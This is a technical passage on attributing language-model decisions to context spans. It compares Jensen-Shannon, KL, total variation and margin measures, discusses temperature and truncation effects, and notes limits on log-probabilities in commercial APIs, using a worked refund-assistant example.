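The first option is to keep the reasoning that the model wrote with the full context, delete the span from the prompt and read the decision token again. This measures the span's direct effect on the step from reasoning to decision. Suppose the refund assistant's reasoning includes "The limit is $200 and the customer is claiming $350, so I should refuse." Deleting the company rule from the prompt will barely change the decision, because the reasoning still contains the limit and the conclusion. The rule will therefore score close to zero even though the refusal depended on it.

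The second is to delete the span and let the model reason again from the start, which measures the total effect. The probability of an answer is now an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(answer | C) = Σ P(r | C) × P(answer | C, r), summed over every possible reasoning text r

Nobody can list every possible text, so the researcher samples perhaps 50 from the full context and 50 from the ablated one, then reads the distribution at the decision token in each. The score is the divergence between the average distributions for the two contexts. Averaging probabilities gives a steadier estimate than counting final answers, but the estimate still contains sampling noise and takes far more compute than two forward passes.

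Regenerating the answer can also turn a small change into a large one. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed one word of the prompt and had the model answer again, the final answer changed on 23.0% of the school maths problems they intervened on. Any small disturbance would probably have caused some of those changes, since one different word early in the reasoning can change the rest of it.

Responses to the same prompt vary so much in wording and structure that it is hard to tell which differences come from a change in the prompt. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) therefore hold the response text fixed in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They added to descriptions of ethical dilemmas a suggestion that the person describing the situation was in the wrong, then compared the next-token distributions with and without the suggestion at every position of the same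 response.

The models' final answers show why the total effect matters too. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses explicitly mentioned the suggestion, so reading the reasoning would usually not have revealed the cause.

Im and colleagues use two fixed responses for each pair of prompts, one written with the suggestion and one without it. Anyone measuring a direct effect should do the same. In the refund example, reasoning written without the rule might conclude that the receipt is valid and the refund is due. If the researcher puts the rule back into the prompt and keeps that reasoning, the decision may well move towards refusal, because the reasoning doesn't address the limit. The rule would then score much higher than it did with the reasoning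 written when the rule was present.

### Reading only part of the distribution

A model's vocabulary can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant to a decision. Researchers often keep only the listed options, or the k most likely tokens, then renormalise by dividing each remaining probability by their total so that they add up to one.

Renormalising can erase the effect the researcher is looking for. Suppose the full context gives 0.88 for "approve" and 0.12 for "refuse". Without the receipt, the assistant would probably ask the customer for one, so these probabilities fall to 0.088 and 0.012, and the remaining 0.9 goes to that request. Renormalised over the two options, both contexts give 0.88 and 0.12, so the receipt scores zero. With a third category for all other responses, it scores 0.76 bits.

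Keeping an "other" category and reporting its probability in both contexts therefore makes sense. The two probabilities also bound the error. At a temperature of 1, the true score is at least as high as the score computed with the "other" category, and higher by at most the average of the two "other" probabilities. If these are 0.02 and 0.04, the true score can be at most 0.03 bits higher. If the average is 0.3, the researcher needs to look at what the model was about to write.

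The two distributions are harder to compare when a token is among the top 20 in one context but not in the other. Im and colleagues had access to the models, so they could look up the probability of every token on either list in both contexts. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* assumes an interface that returns only the top 20. It gives a missing token half the probability of the least likely token on the list, then renormalises. A more cautious method is to keep only the tokens that appear on both lists and group the rest as "other", which can't overstate the score.

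Truncation may matter little when the list covers nearly all the probability. *Sparse but Critical* computed its divergences on only the most likely tokens, up to a set share of the total probability. It found a few large changes among many near-zero ones, and this pattern also held for other shares and for estimates of the full distributions.

### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit. Companies that sell access to closed models return much less, and for many of the strongest models they return no probabilities.

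OpenAI lets users of its Chat Completions interface request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each output position, and warns that it may return fewer. If the token the model produced is outside the top 20, its log-probability appears as the placeholder −9999.0. A program that treats this value as a measurement will report far too large a fall in log-probability. The interface has fields for the log-probabilities of ordinary text and refusals but none for tool calls. To score a choice between tools, the researcher has to ask the model to name a tool in its text, and the model may name a different tool from the one it would call.

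OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers working with the GPT-6 family to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they provide no log-probabilities. For the three models that provide them, the score describes the model with reasoning off, and the model may decide differently when it reasons.

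According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the compatibility layer that lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude models ignores requests for log-probabilities. It also omits Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic's own interface can return only a summary of it, so a researcher can't hold the exact reasoning fixed and has to let the model reason again.

Google offered log-probabilities for earlier Gemini models but has withdrawn them from newer ones. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. J_Kvt later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that they worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. A reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them and described this as intended. LossFunctionary,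 in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found no option for them in Google's newer interface and got a similar reply.

When a model's log-probabilities aren't available, the researcher can only sample many answers and count them. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues tested only open-weight models because their method needs access to the model's cache.

### Whether the top choice changes

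A simpler test is whether deleting a span changes the model's most likely next token. Jiang and colleagues call a word a pivot word if deleting it does this and the word the model wrote is the top choice either before or after the deletion. They added the second condition because a divergence can be large even when the changes involve only words the model didn't write.

The word "and" in their example passes this test. Deleting it cut the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant" became the most likely token, though its own probability stayed at 12.1%.

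The fall from 14.4% to 8.5% guarantees a score of at least about 0.006 bits, which is only a small amount, though shifts among the other words may have made the actual score higher. In the refund example, deleting the receipt gave a score of 0.067 bits, but "approve" remained the top choice at 0.62, so the receipt would fail the test. The test result depends heavily on how close the top two options were before the deletion. Deleting almost any span can flip a nearly tied decision, but deleting a span that cuts the leading option from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves the decision unchanged.

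Checking whether the top choice changes is most useful when the model always writes its most likely token, because a new top choice then changes the text. When the model samples from its probabilities, the fall from 0.88 to 0.62 matters more, since the assistant would refuse about three times as often without the receipt. Finding the top choice requires no extra model runs once the researcher has both distributions, so it makes sense to report it alongside the influence score.

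## Choosing the divergence: Jensen-Shannon and its rivals

Reading the decision token in both contexts gives two distributions over the same outcomes. A divergence reduces the difference between them to one number, and the choice of divergence can change which span ranks highest. In the refund example, some measures rank the company rule above the receipt and others do the reverse, although all of them use the same probabilities. Changing the temperature can also reorder the spans; the figures below use a temperature of 1.

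### From KL to Jensen-Shannon

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over every outcome x

The logarithm is the number of doublings that take an outcome's probability under Q to its probability under P. The sum averages this number over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under P.

If P comes from the full context and Q from the ablated one, the logarithm for each answer is the drop in that answer's log-probability. KL(full‖ablated) is therefore the average log-probability drop over the answers the model would give with the full context. Removing the receipt lowers the log-probability of "approve" by 0.50 bits and raises that of "refuse" by 1.66 bits. Weighted by the full-context probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, these changes give a KL divergence of 0.24 bits.

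Swapping P and Q changes the KL divergence, which becomes 0.32 bits for the receipt. For the company rule, KL(full‖ablated) is 0.51 bits and KL(ablated‖full) is 0.17 bits, so the first direction ranks the rule first and the second ranks the receipt first. The rule's two values are far apart because "refuse" is 48 times more likely with the rule than without it, and the log of that ratio has a weight of 0.12 in the first direction but only 0.002 in the second.

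The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids choosing a direction by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here is the whole calculation for the refund example, with P for the full context and Q for the ablated one:

| Span removed | Outcome | P | Q | M | P × log₂(P/M) | Q × log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (A) | "approve" | 0.881 | 0.998 | 0.939 | −0.082 | 0.087 |
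| Rule (A) | "refuse" | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 0.116 | −0.011 |
| Receipt (B) | "approve" | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.752 | 0.202 | −0.169 |
| Receipt (B) | "refuse" | 0.119 | 0.378 | 0.248 | −0.126 | 0.228 |

For the rule, the P terms, summed before rounding, come to 0.034 bits and the Q terms to 0.075 bits, with a mean of 0.055. The same steps give the 0.067 bits found earlier for the receipt. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum for a whole distribution can't.

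M also keeps the score finite. M(x) is always at least half of P(x), so log₂(P(x)/M(x)) is never more than 1. The same holds for Q, so the JSD can't exceed 1 bit.

The unit is worth checking before comparing scores from different programs. With natural logarithms, the JSD is in nats and its maximum is 0.693. The `jensenshannon` function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root of the JSD and uses nats by default, so it gives 0.22 for the receipt instead of 0.067.

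### What a bit means here

Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose whether to run the model on the full context or the ablated context, then sample one token. The JSD is the average amount of information, in bits, that this token gives about which context was used. This is the mutual information between the token and the context.

Before seeing the token, the friend has 1 bit of uncertainty about which context produced it. In the receipt example, if the token is "refuse", the probability that it came from the ablated context is 76%, and 0.79 bits of uncertainty remain. If it is "approve", the probability that it came from the full context is 59%, and 0.98 bits remain. The model outputs "approve" in about 75% of these trials, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.933 bits. The receipt's score is the reduction in uncertainty, 0.067 bits.

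Each further independent answer adds at most 0.067 bits, so it takes at least 15 answers to settle the question completely. If the score were 1 bit, one token would always be enough.

This reading also explains why merging outcomes can never raise the score. Anyone who sees the exact token can work out its merged group, so the friend can't learn more from the group than from the token. Merging loses nothing when the probability of each token in the group changed by the same factor between the two contexts. In the earlier example of "approve" and "Approve", one spelling became rarer and the other more common, so each was a clue to the context, and merging them lost that information.

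### How large a change a score allows

Total variation (TV) is easier to interpret than the JSD. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which equals the total probability that moves from some outcomes to others. With two options, it is the size of the change in either option's probability. Removing the receipt gives a TV of 0.26, and removing the rule gives 0.12.

Two inequalities connect the measures, and Corander, Remes and Koski (2021), in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions*, give both. (Their variation distance is twice the TV used here.)

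JSD in bits ≤ TV

JSD in nats ≥ TV²/2

The JSD in bits is at most the TV because a matching limit holds for each outcome. An outcome with probabilities p and q contributes at most |p − q|/2 bits to the JSD, and exactly that much only if p and q are equal or one of them is zero. These limits add up to the TV.

The second comes from Pinsker's inequality, under which the KL divergence in nats is at least 2TV². M lies halfway between P and Q, so its TV from each is half the TV between them. Both KL terms are therefore at least TV²/2, and so is their average.

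Solving the inequalities for TV gives its possible range for a given score. With JSD measured in bits, the upper limit is √(2 ln 2 × JSD), or about 1.18 times the square root of the score.

| Score (bits) | Least probability moved | Most probability moved | Lead too large to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
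| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The last column concerns the model's top choice. For the runner-up to overtake it, probability equal to at least half the gap between them has to move, so the top choice can't change if its lead is more than twice the largest possible TV.

Removing a span can change the model's top choice even when the span's score is small. If removal changes the probabilities of "approve" and "refuse" from 58/42 to 42/58, the score is only 0.019 bits, but an assistant that always writes its most likely token would go from approving this refund every time to refusing it every time. This score is below the 0.02 bits that Li and colleagues suggest as a cut-off for flagging an answer as having little support in the context. A score of about 0.02 bits could also come from an option whose probability rose from 0 to 0.04, which would leave the most likely option far ahead.

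The upper limit on TV also caps the effect on any quantity that depends on the decision. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to bound how much a change in context can alter the expected value of an agent's next action. If the refund is worth $100, a score of 0.067 bits means the expected payout changed by at most about $30, and the actual change in the example is $26.

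### When KL is the better choice

KL is a reasonable choice for ablation studies in general. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used it in *Copy Suppression* to study one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, in GPT-2 Small. They removed everything the head did except the behaviour they thought explained its effect, and measured the KL divergence of the model's normal predictions from the altered ones. This was on average 76.9% smaller than the divergence after removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether, so they credited their explanation with 76.9% of the head's effect. They chose KL partly because it is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical, which is also true of the JSD.

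In *IHDec*, Liu and colleagues object that KL forces an arbitrary choice of direction, because an ablation has no natural reference distribution. Li and colleagues make the same objection. The objection seems overstated for influence scores, because the model actually answered the full context, which makes that context a natural reference. KL(full‖ablated) has a clear meaning, and anyone who uses it can state the direction.

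Near-zero probabilities are a more serious problem. Suppose the refund assistant has a 1% chance of writing "escalate" with the full context and a one-in-a-million chance with one span removed. The token then adds 0.13 bits to KL(full‖ablated). If the second probability is one in a trillion, the token adds 0.33 bits, which is more than the receipt's whole KL divergence. If it is zero, the KL divergence is infinite. In all three cases, the token adds at most 0.005 bits to the JSD.

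A softmax doesn't produce exact zeros, but rounding can, and so can an interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. The usual fix is to replace each zero with a tiny number, but Li and colleagues point out that the scores then depend on that number. Adding the KL divergences in both directions gives the Jeffreys divergence, which is symmetric but has the same problem.

KL does have an advantage for whole responses. When the model writes a response from the full context, the log-probability drops of its tokens add up to the drop for the whole response. Averaged over many such responses, this total equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over complete responses. Token-by-token JSDs don't add up this way. The JSD between two distributions over complete responses is at most 1 bit, but the sum of token-by-token JSDs is often larger, and a sum above 1 bit can't be the JSD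 between any two distributions.

### How ARC-JSD performed

Li and colleagues presented ARC-JSD at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. To test the method, they checked whether the sentence with the highest summed divergence for each response was the one the dataset marks as the source of the answer.

The ARC-JSD experiments used three question-answering datasets. TyDi QA supplied 440 English questions, with an average of 4.8 sentences of context. HotpotQA and MuSiQue supplied 1,000 questions each, which require facts from several places. Their contexts averaged 51.1 and 93.6 sentences, respectively. The models were Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma2 with 2 and 9 billion. The rival methods were ContextCite, a gradient-based method called MIRAGE, and ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions to the logits through the model's layers. On MuSiQue, ARC-JSD beat all three,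 with an average accuracy gain of about 10.7%.

The test is imperfect because its labels mark the sentence that supports the answer, while ARC-JSD measures how much each sentence influences the model. If the model answers from what it learned in training, the labelled sentence rightly gets a low score, but this counts as an error. Agreement with the labels is still informative, since a model that answers correctly from a long context has usually used the relevant sentence.

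The scores in the paper's examples appear inconsistent with its formula. Gemma2-2B answered a question about who founded a shipbuilding company with "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." The sentence that names the founders scores 41.86, and the next sentence scores 0.12. Under the formula, each token can add at most 1 bit, so a score of 41.86 would need at least 42 tokens, far more than this answer has. The ranking is clearly right, but the values are not a sound basis for comparison with other scores.

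Li and colleagues also replaced the JSD with KL, TV, the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), keeping the rest of the method the same. The JSD gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation on all three datasets. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so it needs a distance between every pair of tokens. There is no obvious way to define that distance for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. If it is based on spelling, "Paris" is closer to "Party" than to "Lyon". MMD has the same difficulty because it needs a similarity score for every pair of tokens.

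The Wasserstein distance makes more sense when the options have a natural order. If an assistant rates complaints from 1 to 5, moving all the probability from 4 to 5 gives a JSD of 1 bit, and so does moving it all from 1 to 5. The Wasserstein distance is four times as large for the second shift.

### Total variation and rare tokens

Li and colleagues' argument against TV is weaker than their experiment. They say TV is too coarse because it measures how much probability moved but not where. In their example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. One ablation moves 0.05 from the third token to the second, leaving the first on top. Another moves 0.05 from the first token to the second, making the second the top choice. The TV is 0.05 in both cases, though only the second ablation changes the output.

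The JSD distinguishes the two cases but ranks them in the wrong order. By the formula above, the harmless move scores 0.026 bits, and the move that changes the answer scores 0.002 bits, about one-fourteenth as much.

A given change in a token's probability adds more to the JSD when the token is unlikely. For a small change Δ in a token whose average probability is m, the contribution is roughly 0.18 × Δ²/m bits. Moving 0.05 from a token at 0.90 to a rival at 0.10 gives a JSD of 0.004 bits. If one rare token falls from 0.05 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 0.05, the JSD is 0.05 bits, the maximum for a TV of 0.05. The JSD therefore gives more weight than TV to the tail of the distribution.

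JSD still did better in the experiment, and one likely explanation is that Li and colleagues were adding up divergences over whole responses. Suppose that removing one sentence changes the odds at 40 tokens from 51/49 to 49/51, and removing another changes a single token from 90/10 to 10/90. The total TV is 0.8 in both cases, but the total JSD is 0.01 bits for the first sentence and 0.53 for the second. JSD gives very little weight to small shifts between likely tokens, so a sentence that determines one crucial word scores much higher than one that only slightly changes the phrasing. This fits the paper's observation that when a model answered "A mosquito has two wings", the token "two" contributed most to the score.

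If this explanation is right, the advantage mostly disappears at a single decision token, where there is nothing to add up. Whether to prefer the JSD there depends on how much rare outcomes matter. Suppose the refund assistant can also close a customer's account, and one sentence in an email raises the chance of closure from 0 to 5%. Another sentence lowers the chance of approving the refund from 50% to 45%. The TV is 0.05 for both, but the JSD is about 0.025 bits for the first and 0.002 for the second. This emphasis on rare outcomes is useful when checking for dangerous behaviour, but TV is better for estimating how many refund decisions would change.

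### The Bayes error argument

Liu and colleagues give another reason for choosing the JSD. The friend who guesses which context produced a token will sometimes be wrong, even with perfect knowledge of both distributions. The lowest possible error rate, known as the Bayes error, is (1 − TV)/2, which is 0.37 for the receipt. Liu and colleagues say that the JSD is a lower bound on this error, citing Jianhua Lin's 1991 paper *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*.

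This can't be right. If the two contexts never produce the same token, the JSD is 1 bit, but the friend never makes a mistake, so the error is 0. What Lin proved, for two equally likely sources and a JSD in bits, is:

¼ × (1 − JSD)² ≤ Bayes error ≤ ½ × (1 − JSD)

The JSD therefore limits the error from both sides, but through 1 − JSD, and a higher JSD means a lower error.

The conclusion that Liu and colleagues draw, that a small JSD means the two distributions are nearly indistinguishable, is still correct. Lin's lower bound isn't enough to prove it, because at a JSD of 0 it guarantees only that the error is at least 0.25. Corander and colleagues derive a bound that does the job:

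√2 × (½ − Bayes error) ≤ √JSD, with the JSD in nats

At a JSD of 0, this bound means the error must be ½, the same as guessing. At the receipt's score, the error is at least 0.35.

Liu and colleagues also say that low scores reliably indicate low functional impact. That is true if impact means how often a model that samples its answers will choose differently. In the 58/42 example, however, a model that always picks its top choice reverses its decision, even though the friend can guess correctly only 58% of the time.

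### Adding a sign

The JSD measures how far the distribution moved but not in which direction. The rule and the receipt have similar scores, so a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the two spans play similar roles, although they push the decision in opposite directions.

IHDec has the same gap. It intervenes when a lower-priority role scores higher than a higher-priority one, without checking whether the two roles push in opposite directions. A user's question often influences the first word of a reply more than the system prompt does, even when the two agree.

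Yin and colleagues tested what a signed measure adds to JSD. In their system, Anchor, an AI agent writes lessons from its past decisions. Anchor then replays each decision with and without the lesson, and computes the JSD in bits and the change in the probability of the action originally taken. Most of the 2,785 lessons they examined, from simulated household tasks, barely changed the agent's preferences. Of the rest, some made good actions more likely, while others made good actions less likely or bad ones more likely.

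Anchor keeps a lesson from a good decision only if the JSD is at least 0.05 bits and the action becomes more likely and is the top choice with the lesson in place. For a lesson from a bad decision, the threshold is 0.12 bits, and the action has to become less likely or rank below an alternative. The first threshold is lower because the agent often already strongly preferred the good action, which left little room for its probability to rise. The rule in the refund example has a low score for the same reason.

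Checking the direction as well as the size raised the success rate on the household tasks by 28.6% relative to checking the size alone. Anchor adds text to a prompt instead of removing it, but it makes the same comparison, so this result is good evidence that an unsigned score leaves out useful information.

The log-probability drop is one of two common signed measures besides the change in an option's probability. It needs only the probability of one answer, which makes it convenient for long responses and for interfaces that return little else. However, it can miss a large change among the other answers. Suppose the model gives "approve" 0.5, "refuse" 0.4 and "escalate" 0.1 with the full context, and 0.5, 0 and 0.5 with a span removed. The drop for "approve" is zero, but the JSD is 0.30 bits.

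The change in margin is the most direct measure of how strongly a span pushes the model toward one of two options. It has no upper limit, so it ranks the rule above the receipt. McDougall and colleagues used both KL and a measure of this kind, the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" in sentences that should end with "John".

A large change in margin may make little practical difference, though. If removing a span lowers the margin for "approve" from 10 to 6, the chance of refusal rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 400. That is a large relative increase, but it would rarely change a decision. With more than two options, the researcher also has to say which rival option the margin is measured against, because the strongest rival may differ with and without the span.

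This table compares the measures in the refund example. For the signed ones, a positive value means that the span made "approve" more likely.

| Measure | Rule (A) | Receipt (B) | Ranked first by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.055 bits | 0.067 bits | Receipt |
| TV | 0.12 | 0.26 | Receipt |
| KL(full‖ablated) | 0.51 bits | 0.24 bits | Rule |
| KL(ablated‖full) | 0.17 bits | 0.32 bits | Receipt |
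| Log-probability drop for "approve" | −0.18 bits | +0.50 bits | Receipt |
| Change in margin | −4 | +1.5 | Rule |

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used both a JSD and a signed measure based on the margin. They copied internal activity from runs where a small model reasoned step by step into runs where it answered directly. The JSD measured how close the altered run's distribution came to that of the reasoning run. The margin recovery ratio measured the fraction of the margin difference between the two original runs that the copying restored. They treated the two measures as complementary, since a distribution can move closer overall without favouring the correct answer any more than before.

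### Which measures to report

For a decision between two options, the change in margin and the two probabilities contain everything that the other measures use. The JSD is worth adding for comparing these scores with those of decisions that have more options. With several options, the JSD or TV gives the overall size of the change. It should appear beside each option's probability in both contexts, so readers can see which options gained and which lost.

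For a whole response, summed JSD is a good way to rank spans, and the log-probability drop shows whether each span made the response more or less likely. Li and colleagues found that removing the sentence with the highest JSD also caused the largest fall in the likelihood of the answer, so the two measures usually agree on the top span. If they disagree, the researcher should look at the divergence at each token, because the span may have changed the probabilities of words the model could have used without affecting those of the words it did use.

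## Choosing the temperature

At T = 1, the receipt in the refund example has a higher influence score than the company rule, 0.067 bits against 0.055. At T = 4, the rule scores higher, 0.035 bits against 0.006. The logits are the same at both temperatures, so the ranking depends on a setting that the researcher chooses and many papers omit.

### What dividing the logits does

Temperature divides every logit by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. A token that ranks third at T = 1 ranks third at every temperature, although its probability changes. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) therefore adds random vectors to a prompt to get more varied answers from a model, because the vectors can change which tokens rank highest.

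Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between logits. At T = 4, a margin of 2 becomes 0.5, so the probability of "approve" with the full context falls from 0.88 to 0.62. Entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, rises as the probabilities even out. For this decision it is 0.13 bits at T = 0.5, 0.53 at T = 1 and 0.96 at T = 4, and with two options it can't exceed 1 bit. The derivative of entropy with respect to T, in nats, is Var(z)/T³, where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the probabilities at that temperature. Raising T never lowers the entropy because a variance can't be negative.

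A researcher who has saved the logits can try another temperature without new forward passes. Saved log-probabilities work too, because they differ from the logits only by a constant. If the log-probabilities were computed at a temperature of 0.7, multiplying them by 0.7 undoes the scaling.

Both contexts need the same T. Comparing the full context at T = 1 with itself at T = 4 gives a divergence of 0.067 bits, the same as the receipt's score, even though nothing was removed. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) deliberately compares the same logits at two temperatures to find the response tokens most sensitive to temperature, and gives those tokens more weight in training.

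### Saturation

The main reason to raise T is saturation. When an option's probability is close to 1, a large change in its margin can barely move it. Suppose removing a span cuts the margin for "approve" from 10 to 4. The probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.982, and the score at T = 1 is about 0.009 bits. If the same drop of 6 took the margin from 3 to −3, the score would be 0.72 bits, about 80 times as high.

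At T = 4 the margins of 10 and 4 become 2.5 and 1. The probabilities are 0.92 and 0.73, and the score is 0.049 bits. The score peaks at about 0.056 bits near T = 3 and falls as T rises further, because a very high temperature makes both distributions nearly uniform.

The low score at T = 1 accurately describes the assistant's behaviour, because the assistant would still approve about 98% of the time without the span. But the span supplied 6 of the 10 points of margin, which could matter if the conversation continues. If a later message lowered the margin by 5, the assistant would approve with the span (margin 5) and probably refuse without it (margin −1).

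Saturation is therefore another exception to Liu and colleagues' claim in *IHDec* that low scores mean low impact. If a model is almost certain of the first token of its reply, the system prompt can shift the logits a lot and still score close to zero.

Some scores are near zero because removing the span barely changes the logits, rather than because of saturation. This may be true of the single image patches that Yang and colleagues removed, since the scores of two of them differed by only about 0.00001. In such cases, no temperature will reveal a strong effect, and the researcher needs to remove a larger span. Printing the margins with and without the span shows whether saturation or a small change in the logits explains the score.

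### How the ranking changes with T

Here are the scores in the refund example, in bits, at six temperatures:

| T | Rule (A) | Receipt (B) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.061 | Receipt |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.108 | Receipt |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.067 | Receipt |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.023 | Rule |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.006 | Rule |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.002 | Rule |

Removing the receipt lowers the margin from 2 to 0.5, where the model is close to undecided. A low temperature magnifies the difference because the decision stays nearly certain with the full context but is in real doubt without the receipt. Removing the rule raises the margin from 2 to 6, which has little effect on the decision at a low temperature because "approve" was already almost certain. A high temperature makes the decisions less certain, so the larger change in margin from removing the rule counts for more.

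The two scores cross just below T = 1.1, so a small increase in temperature from T = 1 reverses their ranking. A cut-off chosen at one temperature also doesn't carry over to another. In the table, the receipt's score is well above Li and colleagues' suggested 0.02-bit cut-off at T = 1 but below it at T = 4.

### The limit at low temperature

As T approaches 0, the softmax gives all the probability to the token with the highest logit. If that token is the same in both contexts, the distributions become identical and the score goes to 0. If it differs, the distributions stop overlapping and the score goes to 1 bit. The score can approach a value in between only when tokens tie exactly for the highest logit.

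The low-temperature score is therefore equivalent to the top-choice test that Jiang and colleagues use as part of their definition of a pivot word. The earlier example, where "approve" and "refuse" go from 58/42 to 42/58, scores 0.019 bits at T = 1 and 0.77 bits at T = 0.1. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) notes that KL can become infinite at T = 0, so it can't be used in this limit.

### The limit at high temperature

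To derive the high-temperature limit, suppose there are K options and removing a span changes the logit of option i by dᵢ.

1. When T is large, the softmax is close to uniform, and the probability of option i is approximately (1/K) × (1 + (zᵢ − z̄)/T), where z̄ is the mean logit.
2. Removing the span therefore changes that probability by about (dᵢ − d̄)/(KT), where d̄ is the mean of the changes.
3. A small change Δ in an outcome with probability m adds about Δ²/(8m) nats to the JSD. This is the same approximation as in the discussion of rare tokens, but in nats. Here m is about 1/K.
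4. Adding up over the options gives:

JSD ≈ Var(d) / (8T²) nats

Var(d) is the variance of the logit changes, with every option counted equally.

With two options, the variance is a quarter of the squared change in margin, so the score is approximately (change in margin)²/(32T²). The margin changes by 4 for the rule and 1.5 for the receipt, so the approximation makes the rule's score 7.1 times the receipt's. At T = 8, the actual ratio is already 6.7. For a two-option decision, a very high temperature therefore produces the same ranking as the size of the change in margin.

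The score shrinks towards zero as the temperature T grows, so scores at different temperatures aren't directly comparable. Multiplying each score by T² removes most of the shrinkage at high temperatures and makes plots easier to read.

The high-temperature limit is awkward for a full vocabulary because it gives every token the same weight, even unlikely tokens that have almost none at T = 1. Suppose removing a span raises the logit of "approve" by 2, lowers that of "refuse" by 2 and shifts the logits of 150,000 other tokens by random amounts of about 0.5. The two options then account for about 0.02% of the variance, and the rest comes from tokens that the model would never write at that point.

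This can happen well before the limit. Suppose "approve" has a logit of 20 and 150,000 other tokens each have a logit of 0. The probability of "approve" is 99.97% at T = 1 and 0.1% at T = 4. Anyone who raises the temperature to study a decision should therefore restrict the distribution to the options first. Even then, a very unlikely option can distort the result. If removing a span raises the probability of "escalate" from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit rises by about 7 relative to the others, and at a high temperature this counts as a major effect.

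### What unlikely tokens can reveal

Unlikely tokens are a nuisance when you want to explain a decision, but they can show whether the model has lost relevant information. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) studies programs that shorten a model's context to save computation. It aims to detect cases where the model gives the same answer even though the shortened text has lost the evidence for it.

Each score was tested by deleting a sentence that supported the answer to a question and, separately, a sentence from the same paragraph that had exactly as many tokens but didn't support the answer. A score passes if it is higher for the supporting sentence, so guessing would pass 50% of the time. Both deletions shorten the prompt equally, so a score can't pass just by responding to length.

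They then computed the JSD at the first answer token for 457 questions from their development data, using five temperatures. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that passed.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 8 | T = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.4 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 81.4 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

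Among cases where the answer stayed the same, raising T from 1 to 16 improved the pass rate in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 4.1 to 20.6 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement comes by T = 4. Most of the changes between successive values of T are too small to be statistically clear.

The same increase made the JSD worse at detecting changed answers. Lei and Liu measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. It fell by 5.4 to 18.5 points in four of the eight combinations and showed no clear change in the other four. A high temperature was better for detecting lost evidence, but T = 1 was at least as good for detecting a changed answer.

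One of their cases shows how badly T = 1 can do at the first task. Olmo-3-7B was asked whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. It answered "No" with the full text, and also when either the sentence giving Lang's birthplace or a sentence about an expedition was deleted. At T = 1, the JSD was about 4,700 times higher for deleting the expedition sentence than for deleting the birthplace sentence. They computed KL divergence at both T = 1 and T = 16, and it ranked the birthplace sentence first only at T = 16. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

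Lei and Liu's own score, SELD, doesn't require choosing a temperature. It is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and dividing a list by T doesn't change that correlation. In a larger test with 2,414 questions and four models, SELD passed 82.7% of the time when the answer stayed the same, compared with 70.3% for the JSD at T = 1.

SELD also excludes changes in the model's overall confidence, which affect the JSD at any temperature. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes* that the length of a model's final internal vector multiplies all the logits, so it works like 1/T. Removing a span could shorten that vector and make the model less certain without changing its relative preferences.

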